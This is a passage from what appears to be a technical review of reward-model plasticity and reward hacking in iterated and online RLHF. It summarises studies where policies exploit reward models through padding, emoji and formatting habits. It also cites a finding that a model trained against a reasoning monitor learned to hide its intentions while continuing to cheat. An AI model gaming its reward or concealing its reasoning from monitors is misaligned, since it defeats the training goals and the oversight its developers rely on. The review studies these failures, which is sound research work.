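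Springer and colleagues also found a loss of plasticity that forgetting doesn't explain. Very long pretraining eventually made small models worse at two new classification tasks, even with the best learning rate for each model. Pretraining settings also affect how well a model learns later. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay. The amount that gave the best results after fine-tuning was 3 to 10 times the usual 0.1, and in some cases it made the pretraining loss worse. Developers choosing a base for a reward model therefore can't rely on its pretraining loss to predict how well it will learn.

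Many reward models start from a model that has also had several stages of post-training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, trained a model on general instructions, mathematics, code and safety in turn, and after each stage measured how well it learned a further task on a fixed budget. The score fell at every stage, from 71.0 to 60.7, as the effective rank of the model's features fell. This is weak evidence of lost plasticity, because the results cover one sequence of stages in one model family and forgetting useful general skills could produce the same decline.

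Forgetting could make a reward model just as exploitable as declining plasticity could. If training on comparisons erodes a reward model's ability to do arithmetic, the model may stop penalizing wrong sums, and a policy can exploit that. Restarting each round from the pretrained weights undoes forgetting from earlier rounds, but not damage from pretraining. Since warm-started and restarted reward models both inherit that damage, it can't explain why a warm-started one learns less.

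Training on old comparisons along with new ones also limits forgetting, but it can slow new learning. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on ten groups of classes in turn. The more old images they kept in the training data, the worse the classifiers did on each new group. This is partly because the old data dilutes the new. For example, 5,000 new comparisons added to 45,000 old ones make up only a tenth of each batch. Dilution doesn't explain all of the effect, because resetting the weights before each group sped up learning even with all the old images included.

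### Dormant units in a transformer

A dead ReLU unit gets no gradient, but most transformers use smoother activation functions. The networks in the eight-language experiment used GELU, h = z · Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At z = −3 the output is about −0.004, so the unit looks dormant, but it still gets a gradient because the slope is −0.012. With Adam, even a weak gradient can move the weights at close to normal speed if it is consistent. The slope is practically zero only when z is very negative, around −6. A dormant GELU unit therefore contributes little but may still be able to recover.

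Each transformer layer also adds its output to its input, so gradients can get past a layer even if all its units are dormant. This helps explain how the 53M network kept learning with one layer almost entirely dormant.

Normalization also helps. Most current designs normalize the input to each layer, so growing activations in earlier layers can't by themselves push a unit's sum far below zero, though the unit's own weights still can.

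Some newer models, including the one Schulz used, have units that multiply a gate by another weighted sum. Dividing the weights of that sum by 100 and multiplying the unit's outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged but cuts the unit's activation by a factor of 100. A unit of average activity would then be at about the 0.01 threshold for dormancy, so a rising dormancy count in such a network could partly reflect a change of scale. Schulz removed these differences in scale before testing because they can affect how fast a network learns.

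The number of dormant units also depends on the inputs, as *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. A unit in a reward model might be silent on ordinary answers because it detects a rare fault. Measuring dormancy only on the original comparisons would class that unit as useless, although it may be the one that detects an exploit.

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) trains far fewer weights. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 addition has 131,072 trainable weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Dormant units in the frozen network can change only through these additions. Developers can restore the pretrained model exactly by discarding the addition after each round, but changes accumulate as usual if they merge it into the weights and add another. *FLoRA* uses a similar low-rank method to stop robots' reward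 networks from forgetting earlier preferences.

A low-rank reward model may also fail to learn a correction because it had too little capacity from the start. In Schulz's trial runs, the model didn't learn the game reliably with low-rank additions to its attention weights, but it did when all the weights in its last few feedforward blocks were trained.

### Measurements on reward models

Nobody appears to have published measurements of plasticity or dormant units in a language reward model over repeated updates. Some researchers have looked inside reward models for other reasons. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into more interpretable features, to find cases where rewording that preserves meaning flips the reward model's preference. Such flaws are exploitable, but finding them doesn't show whether more training could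 fix them.

The closest thing to evidence from a production system comes from Cohere, whose reward models tended to memorize their comparisons. Performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data, so the developers trained on the larger dataset for only one pass. This is a failure to generalize rather than a loss of trainability. It also appears within a few billion tokens, long before the kind of decline that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured.

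## Language reward models trained afresh between rounds

Reward models that restart from their original weights each round carry over no plasticity loss from earlier rounds, so they make a useful control. If policies still exploit them, exploitation doesn't require that loss.

### Four rounds from the same weights

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small open models. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model stood in for human labelers. Each round went as follows:

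1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picks the better one.
2. A new reward model starts from the same fine-tuned language model, with a new random head, and makes five passes over the comparisons.
3. A policy trains against the new reward model with PPO for 6,000 steps.

The KL penalty was only 0.0001 per nat, so it barely constrained the policy. Moving 200 nats subtracted 0.02 points from its reward. The researchers measured gold reward every 300 steps on 2,000 unseen instructions, and ran most settings with eight random seeds.

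In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy moved more than about 200 nats, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distances, provided the policy also restarted from its original weights each time. The zero point is arbitrary, so the size of the fall matters more than the reward's sign. Gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every setting.

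Wolf and colleagues also compared the distribution of the reward model's scores with that of the gold model's, after putting both on a common scale. The two distributions grew more alike as the policy's answers approached the kind in the training comparisons, then diverged as the policy moved further. This happened in all four rounds, and fastest in the first. Each new reward model failed on answers too far from those in its training comparisons, though none had been through an earlier round of training. Plasticity lost between rounds therefore can't explain these failures or the leveling off.

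The experiment is less informative about strong reward models. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and the ones in this experiment had 1,000 in the first round. Too little data may explain part of the early collapse.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that repeated retraining converges. A reward model is stable if retraining it on the outputs of a policy trained against it produces the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees steady progress toward a stable model, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally violates this condition. For example, if answer A scores 5.00 and answer B scores 4.99, raising B's score by 0.02 switches the best policy from always giving A to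 always giving B. A strong KL penalty would make the switch more gradual, but theirs was very weak. So each new reward model may encounter outputs quite unlike those the previous one was trained on, however well both models learn.

### Pooling old and new comparisons

A reward model retrained from fresh weights loses what it had learned, so that knowledge has to come from the comparisons it is trained on. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of building the training set, restarting the policy each time.

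| Training set in round four | Comparisons | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Much better than round one |
| Equal samples from all rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better than the latest round only |
| Everything pooled | 4,000 | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

The pooled set was four times as large, which probably accounts for much of its advantage. But the two smaller sets also prevented the collapse, even though they were no larger than the first round's. The source of the comparisons evidently matters as well as their number. The latest-round setting had only four seeds, so its narrow loss to sampling is weak evidence that it performs worse.

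A much larger experiment supports this. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues trained 52-billion-parameter policies against two sets of reward data of the same size. One set had about 44,000 comparisons, mostly between answers from early models. The other had about 15,000 of these comparisons, 15,000 between answers chosen by best-of-n sampling, and 15,000 between answers from policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed set.

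Newer comparisons are also harder to learn from. That project's final reward model, trained on all the data, correctly ranked 74% of held-out pairs with answers from early models, 70% with answers from best-of-n sampling, and 67% with answers from RLHF policies. A warm-started reward model that did worse on each new batch might seem to be losing plasticity when the answers in each pair were just closer in quality. Distinguishing the two would require testing a freshly trained model on the same pairs.

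Keeping the old reward models instead of the old comparisons worked less well. Wolf and colleagues combined all the reward models trained so far by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With 70 million parameters, none of these methods did as well as pooling the comparisons. With 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score came close by the fourth round.

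### When the policy doesn't start afresh

Restarting the reward model didn't help much when the policy continued from its previous weights. These policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from their original weights improved every round with the same method of sampling comparisons. Starting each policy partway between its previous starting and final weights produced steady improvement on average, but didn't recover the runs that had overoptimized most.

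Wolf and colleagues blame lost entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become too predictable. This makes correction slow even when the new reward model is right. Suppose a policy gives a good answer with probability p and a bad one otherwise, and the good answer scores one point higher. The average push on the good answer's log-odds is then p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.001, or 250 times weaker, because the policy almost never produces the good answer and so almost never receives the higher reward.

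This would be a failure of the policy, not the reward model. The evidence for it is indirect because the study doesn't report entropy. A policy that has trained for up to 24,000 steps without a restart may also have lost plasticity.

A predictable policy can also harm the next reward model, since few comparisons will then show how much people dislike a flaw that most answers share. Bai and colleagues worried that the policy's falling entropy would narrow their data in this way. They partly avoided the problem by collecting answers from several policies at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

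### Retraining on known exploits

Wolf and colleagues collected comparisons without looking for particular flaws, whereas Baldo and colleagues (2026) identified specific exploits and retrained their reward model against them.

They found the exploits with Dynalize, a method that leaves the reward model alone and corrects its score during policy training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's answers, looks for bad habits among those the reward model favors, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every answer against the current list of penalties. The policy receives

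r(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of penalties that the answer triggers)

A penalty leaves the list once no sampled answer triggers it. In the counseling task, Dynalize wrote 20 penalties in 200 steps, for habits such as explaining the neuroscience behind a simple exercise. On MindEval, an outside benchmark scored from 1 to 6, the policy trained on the reward model alone peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while the policy trained with Dynalize ended at 3.80. Two other language models that judged the same conversations also rated the Dynalize policy higher. Developers can therefore counter some exploits without training the reward model further.

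To see whether retraining could do the same, the researchers turned the training answers into about 15,000 new comparisons, each between two answers to the same prompt. The preferred answer triggered no penalties and scored above the 75th percentile on the old reward model, while the rejected answer triggered at least one penalty. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so.

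Accuracy on the test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. The MindEval score of a policy trained against the new reward model again rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising.

Baldo and colleagues describe the new reward model's exploits as mostly different from the old ones, but many look similar in the paper's lists. Both lists include asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words before asking anything, offering a menu of possible answers, and lecturing on why a technique works. A language model wrote both lists from small samples, so an item on both doesn't show that the behavior was equally common or that the new reward model still scored it as highly. Scoring the old exploits with the new reward model would have settled the second point, but the paper reports no such test.

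Most of the original penalties were for padding, but some of the new exploits are very short, including sign-offs as curt as "Night." The added pairs may have taught the reward model to prefer short answers too strongly, and the policy may have exploited that preference. If so, the reward model absorbed the corrections and changed a great deal in response, but generalized incorrectly from them.

The corrections were also imperfect. No human judged the new pairs. Because the preferred answers had to score well on the old reward model, that model probably already ranked many of the pairs correctly, so those pairs added little new information. Choosing answers this way also passes on any bias that the penalties missed. If the old reward model overvalued a cheerful tone, for example, the preferred answers would tend to be cheerful, and the new model would learn the same preference.

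The paper doesn't state which weights the new reward model started from. Retraining on both the original and new comparisons suggests a fresh start, but developers can also retrain the old weights on both sets. This makes the test a weaker control than Wolf and colleagues' test, in which the reward models were definitely trained afresh. It does show that a reward model can be retrained with 15,000 additional targeted comparisons, keep its accuracy and remain exploitable.

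### What developers do between rounds

Several published recipes restart the reward model, though seldom because of plasticity. In every round, Bai and colleagues mixed new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new reward model on the result instead of continuing with the same one. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the developers of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, likewise kept their initial 1.5 million public comparisons in the data throughout. But keeping old data doesn't settle which weights a new model should start from. Malik and colleagues call it standard practice to start the first reward model from a supervised fine-tuned language model, which leaves open what later ones should start from.

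In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of a production system. They improved the models behind Meta's social chatbots over 15 versions, using reward models that started from Llama 3.1 70B and were trained on all the comparisons collected so far. The report implies, but doesn't state, that each new reward model restarted from Llama. The table compares successive reward models on three batches of comparisons. "Static" pairs are alternative replies to a recorded conversation, and "live" pairs come from annotators chatting with the model.

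| Newest batch | Static, previous model | Static, new model | Live, previous model | Live, new model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

Each reward model scored close to chance on live comparisons collected after it was trained. When the developers added the new batch and trained a new model, accuracy rose 12 to 14 points on the live comparisons and 12 to 17 points on the static ones. Later reward models learned their newest batch about as well as the first learned its own, and accuracy on older batches didn't fall.

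Even so, one of the policies exploited its reward model badly. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, when successful versions had usually won 50% to 65% of such comparisons. A second reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, favored version 12 only 43.7% of the time. Emoji use had jumped, and the amount of time or activity per active user, which the developers call engagement depth, fell by 2.9%. Engagement is a crude measure of what people want, but it was the developers' goal. Nie and colleagues responded by changing the annotation guidelines and the mix of data, and by optimizing less, aiming for reward-model win rates of about 60%. The next three versions raised engagement again.

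Overfitting is the usual reason for restarting. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, restart from the same public reward model each time so that it won't overfit prompts it has already seen. Over two updates, the reward model's score on RewardBench rose from 84.7 to 87.0. But their method uses no new human labels. It labels the updated policy's answer as better than the previous policy's, and discards a pair only when the old reward model scores the previous policy's answer much higher. If the update had moved the policy toward an exploit, the old reward model would probably score the exploit higher, and the new one would learn to favor it more, especially if the new model were more plastic.

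*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that the best reward model depends on which policy produced the comparisons, which is a more fundamental reason to retrain completely. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 75% of the time. No set of scores can fit all three preferences. If a policy produces only the pairs A–B and B–C, the best-fitting scores put A first, then B, then C, with gaps of 1.1 points (ln 3). If a later policy produces only B–C and C–A, they put B first, then C, then A. The reward model now has to reverse its ranking of A and B, although nobody's preferences have changed. Changing targets like these can make networks lose plasticity. But the argument doesn't show that the old weights are a bad starting point for learning the new ranking.

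Warm starts also occur within a single round. The two-stage recipe in *Command A* trains on lower-quality samples first, then continues from the resulting weights on the better samples. The paper reports no comparison with a model trained on the better samples alone.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare warm-started and fresh language reward models on identical data. Wolf and colleagues always restarted theirs, and Baldo and colleagues trained only one new model. Their results show that exploitation can persist even when no plasticity is lost between rounds, but they do not show how much worse a warm start would make it.

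The closest evidence is still *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, in which Ash and Adams found that warm-started image classifiers were less accurate on new images than networks trained from scratch, even when training was continued only once. However, their fresh networks started from random weights, while a fresh language reward model starts from pretrained weights.

Warm starts did not significantly harm logistic regression, because its loss has no separate local minima where training can get stuck. When only a reward model's linear output head trains, the Bradley-Terry loss is exactly a logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features, so continuing from an old head should do little harm if training runs long enough. However, training only the head prevents the reward model from learning new features.

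The experiment by Wolf and colleagues could test warm starts with one small change, which is to start each reward model from the previous round's weights. But if warm-started and freshly trained reward models each trained a separate policy throughout, the policies would soon write different answers, and the two kinds of reward model would no longer be trained on the same comparisons. A cleaner design would save the comparisons from one series of rounds, train both kinds of reward model on them, optimize identical policies against each to the same KL divergence, and compare the gold rewards.

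With pooled data and five passes per round, a warm-started reward model would see the first round's comparisons 20 times by the end of round four, while a fresh one would see them five times. Cohere's reward models collapsed on a second pass over the same data, so the extra repetition could do harm by itself. A third reward model could control for this by starting fresh and seeing each comparison as often as the warm-started one had. Researchers would also need to record training loss and accuracy on unseen comparisons, since *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that curing plasticity loss should improve both.

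Running eight seeds for each of two kinds of reward model would take roughly 850 processor-hours, so compute isn't much of an obstacle. Four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on one Nvidia A100 processor, and scoring the results with the gold model took another 18.

Four rounds may be too few, though. With pooled data, a warm-started reward model would receive about 1,600 updates in total. The 83-million-parameter language model in the eight-language experiment received about 340 times as many before its learning slowed. A short test could reveal the kind of damage that Ash and Adams found, but finding no difference after four rounds would be weak evidence about a reward model that developers had updated for years.

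## Language reward models updated while the policy trains

When developers update a reward model at every step of policy training, they keep changing the same weights without ever resetting them. This can gradually damage the reward model's ability to learn, and the policy can exploit whatever it fails to learn. The few published experiments of this kind with language models have mostly gone well, but they were short.

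### A new pair for each problem

*Cooper* trains a policy on math problems with known answers. Its reward model has 1.5 billion parameters. It reads the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution, then returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the solution is to be correct. The researchers first trained it on 58,738 solutions by 11 language models, using only those that a rule-based checker and another language model had judged the same way. Each step of policy training then goes as follows:

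1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model scores them.
2. The rule-based checker finds solutions with the right final answer, and one of these, chosen at random, becomes the preferred solution.
3. An assistant language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. If the checker still accepts the rewrite, the assistant tries again.
4. GRPO updates the policy using the scores from the first step.
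5. The reward model trains on the new pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, skipping any problem without a valid pair.

In a test on 1,098 solutions, the checker accepted 360, of which 345 (96%) were correct, so the preferred solutions are nearly always right. It also rejected 204 correct solutions, 28% of its rejections, so its check on the rewrites is weaker. Most rewrites should be wrong anyway, because the assistant is instructed to make errors.

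The main policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained on 10,000 problems for ten passes, or about 195 steps. When the reward model was frozen, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 from about step 120, while accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, fell from 58% to below 52%. When the reward model was updated, accuracy reached 58.05% and the reward stayed near 0.5. The researchers repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

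| Reward during training | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, average of five tests | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, average of five tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 54.6% | 54.6% | 29.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.7% | 29.2% | 20.7% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker alone | 57.6% | 57.5% | 34.2% | 42.2% |
| Updated reward model | 58.1% | 58.0% | 34.9% | 42.7% |

The collapse seems to have continued well past the initial drop, given the 29.7% for the frozen reward model. The paper reports an average of 38.9% for this policy, but the policy's five scores average 29.2%.

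Training with the updated reward model avoided the collapse that occurred with the frozen one, but it scored only half a point higher than training with the checker alone. The frozen model's scores had also saturated, since a reward near 1.0 lies on the flat end of a sigmoid. GRPO would then have magnified tiny differences between solutions, which may have made the collapse worse.

The updates don't correct exploits directly, because the rejected solutions are the assistant's rewrites rather than the policy's own bad solutions. The reward model learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones that resemble the policy's current output. If the policy stopped producing correct solutions, there would be no new pairs, and the updates would stop when they were most needed. The method therefore has to prevent exploitation from reaching that point.

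The reward model also received up to 100,000 new pairs, based on the same problems the policy was training on. Some of the benefit could come from this extra data rather than from keeping up with the policy. *Cooper* doesn't include a control that trains the reward model on equally many pairs from the starting policy and then freezes it, which would help separate the two effects.

### Reading the policy's hidden states

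*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that updates the reward model by giving it access to the policy's internal activity instead of new labels from people or a checker.

An ordinary language reward model condenses an answer into a vector, H, which a linear head turns into a score. R2M also collects the policy's last-layer hidden states, one vector for each token. A cross-attention module uses H to decide how much weight each of these vectors gets, and combines them into a second vector, Ĥ. The head then scores the mixture

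(1 − ω) · Ĥ + ω · H, with ω = max(½ + ½ cos(πt/T), Ω)

where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. At first ω is 1, so the hidden states have no effect. It falls to its minimum, Ω, a little before the halfway point. In the experiments Ω was 0.6 or 0.7, so the vector from the policy's hidden states never got more than 40% of the weight.

After each policy update, R2M trains the cross-attention module and the head and keeps the language model beneath them frozen. For each prompt, it treats the answer that the reward model scored highest as preferred and the one scored lowest as rejected. If the highest-scoring answer is an exploit, this trains the reward model to favor it even more.

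Huang and colleagues also found that scores bunched together late in training, so they added a second term to the loss. It standardizes the scores for each prompt, converts them into probabilities with a softmax, and penalizes high entropy. But standardizing removes the size of the gaps, so halving every gap leaves this term unchanged. The term favors having one answer score above the rest. With eight answers, the entropy is 1.06 if one scores above seven equal ones, and 1.75 if four tie at a high score and four tie at a low score.

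The next table shows results for policies trained with RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. The dialogue policy was Llama 3 8B, and its win rates are corrected for length. The summarization policy had 2.8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with reference summaries.

| Reward model | Dialogue | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
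| None (starting policy) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Trained on more preference data, then frozen | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Ordinary model with updates to its head only | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M without updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating a reward model is not enough by itself. Head-only updates, which also used the reward model's own scores as labels, improved dialogue by 2.6 points but cut the summary win rate by 8.4 points. The hidden states were evidently useful, because replacing them with random noise reduced R2M's dialogue win rate to 25.4%.

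The reward model also became more accurate on 1,024 held-out comparisons. The original was 72.3% accurate. Adding the untrained cross-attention module reduced this to 69.2%, and 100 steps of updates with the Llama policy raised it to 78.6%.

These results are less direct evidence about exploitation than *Cooper*'s. Policies trained against the frozen reward model still improved on their starting points, so R2M had no collapse to prevent. R2M's policies moved further from their starting points, yet won more often and wrote shorter answers, which suggests they exploited the reward less. But final win rates don't show whether quality had peaked earlier, and Huang and colleagues didn't compare gold reward at equal KL divergence.

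R2M is also a poor test of dormant units. With the Llama policy, the module and head have about 34 million weights but no ReLU or tanh units that could die or saturate. The attention weights can still saturate by concentrating on a single token.

### How quickly a policy responds to a new reward model

Even a perfectly corrected reward model helps only if the policy then changes its behavior. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested the policy's response separately. They trained six 1.7-billion-parameter policies against one reward model for 600 steps, switched reward models, and, after a short transition, trained for another 200 steps.

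The main experiment used eight edited reward models and a placebo that kept the old preferences. All nine were trained from the same base model on the same pairs of answers, and only the labels differed. The edited models' labels raised or lowered the reward for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, or lists of resources. Using all nine with each policy took 54 runs.

They predicted how the policy would respond from answers it had written before the switch. If f counts a feature, such as headers, and Δr is the change in an answer's score, then

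change in average f ≈ κ · average over prompts of Cov(f, Δr)

where κ reflects how far training moves the policy. Suppose four answers to a prompt have 0, 10, 20 and 30 headers, and the edit changes their scores by 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The covariance is −2.5, so the policy should use fewer headers. If the edit instead lowers all four scores by 0.5, the covariance is zero and the policy has no reason to change. The covariance is also zero if every answer has 20 headers, which is another way to see why a policy with predictable answers is slow to correct.

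Answer length ran out of control under two of the edits, so the analysis excludes them. For the other six, the formula's forecast had the same sign for every starting policy in 20 changes, and it predicted the direction of all 20 correctly. It also explained 82% of the response in headers, list markers and length.

They also switched three of the policies to reward models trained on 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons instead of the original 3,000. At steps 20 to 30 after the switch, the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed and the gold reward had risen in all nine runs. The reward model trained on 80,000 comparisons narrowed the gap most. Better reward models can therefore reduce exploitation even after a policy has spent hundreds of steps optimizing against a worse one.

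At first, the forecast ranked the artificial edits' effects on the gap almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94, but by steps 160 to 200 the order had largely reversed, with a correlation of −0.77. The late increases in the gap came from behavior outside the five tracked features. They were largest where the policy had moved furthest, which was after edits that cut the reward for headers. In a follow-up test, policies again moved further after a cut than after an equal increase, but this time the gold reward didn't fall with the distance, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

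The study also measured how fast policies respond to a change in reward. After the reward for formatting increased, a policy made about 63% of its eventual change in 28 steps at the usual KL penalty. A reward model that changes only every few hundred steps would therefore leave the policy plenty of time to exploit it. But the study doesn't test whether a reward model can keep learning, because each edited reward model started from the base model.

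### Far shorter than the runs that lost plasticity

*Cooper*'s longest possible run of updates is short by the standards of plasticity research. Its 100,000 pairs, with up to 4,096 tokens for each prompt and solution, contain at most about 0.8 billion tokens. The formula that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted to smaller networks predicts that a network with 1.5 billion parameters starts losing plasticity at about 2.5 trillion tokens, roughly 3,000 times as many. R2M's dialogue runs had 100 steps and at most 26 million answer tokens. Chi and colleagues updated their discriminator for thousands of steps, but that is probably far fewer updates than the 83-million-parameter network in the eight-language experiment received before its learning slowed.

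Success in these runs therefore doesn't show that a reward model could keep learning from corrections for years. The runs are better evidence against quicker kinds of damage, such as memorizing the training data. *Cooper*'s reward model saw the same 10,000 problems up to ten times, with new solutions each time, and its accuracy on a separate benchmark stayed near 89.7%, varying by less than half a percentage point.

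### Other reasons an update can fail

If a reward model kept rewarding an exploit after only a few hundred updates, lost plasticity would be one of the less likely explanations.

The labels may be wrong, for example when R2M's highest-scoring answer is an exploit. *Cooper* avoids most labeling errors by using reference answers, but people asking for advice or a story don't supply them.

The updates may also be too small. Suppose the reward model scores an exploit 3 points above a better answer, and each update narrows the gap by 0.05 times the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss. The gradient falls from 0.95 to 0.5 as the gap closes, so the two scores become equal after about 79 updates. If the reward model is updated once per policy step, a policy that responds as quickly as those in the editing study could have made most of its shift toward the exploit by then. Updates ten times larger would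 close the gap in about eight steps. A low learning rate can therefore look like lost plasticity, but a fresh reward model trained at the same rate would also be slow.

Larger updates increase the risk of forgetting. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned a reward model on corrections alone, its accuracy on safety comparisons fell almost to chance. The steady accuracy of the reward model in *Cooper* is evidence against forgetting on that scale, although the benchmark may not cover the mistakes this policy would exploit.

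The policy and reward model may also settle on a shared error, as Wang and colleagues (not the group behind the editing study) argue in their survey of reward hacking. One of their two main sources is the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, in which overoptimization shrank. The more convincing source is a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, which found that a model trained against a monitor that read its reasoning could learn to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat. R2M's self-labeling could also lead to a shared error. The training loss would be low because the reward model agrees with its own labels, so only an outside judge would reveal the problem.

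Exploits can persist even when the changing part of the reward has no weights, such as the list of written penalties in Dynalize, the method from Baldo and colleagues. Replies starting with "Okay" spread as they had without penalties until the list included a penalty that explicitly covered them. Some rarer habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalized, but the most common ones continued at low rates until the end of training. In a neural reward model, the same delay and persistence could easily be mistaken for lost plasticity.

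### What the researchers measured

None of these studies of changing language reward models reports dormant units, effective rank or how well the reward model can still fit new labels. *Cooper* tracks accuracy on a fixed benchmark, Huang and colleagues measured accuracy before and after training, and the editing study tracked the policy's behavior. Zhang and colleagues tracked dormant units throughout training, but in a critic and an image generator. The updates in *Cooper* and R2M also succeeded overall, so neither had a clear failure that dormant or saturated units could explain.

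The bunched scores in R2M are the closest thing to a warning sign. Huang and colleagues attribute them to the policy's answers becoming more alike, but report that the bunching was worse with R2M than with an ordinary reward model. Scoring the same varied set of answers throughout training would help show whether the reward model itself had become less sensitive. If it had, those scores would bunch together too, whereas they would stay spread out if only the policy's answers had changed.

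Measuring dormancy or saturation alone wouldn't show whether *Cooper*'s reward model loses plasticity. Dormancy is an unreliable sign of lost plasticity, and researchers have no common definition of a saturated neuron, as Klein and colleagues point out. Researchers could instead adapt the test from the eight-language experiment, by saving the reward model every 50 steps and training a copy of each version on the same unseen pairs. If later versions learned those pairs more slowly or generalized from them less well, the reward model would have lost plasticity, even if few of its units were dormant or saturated.
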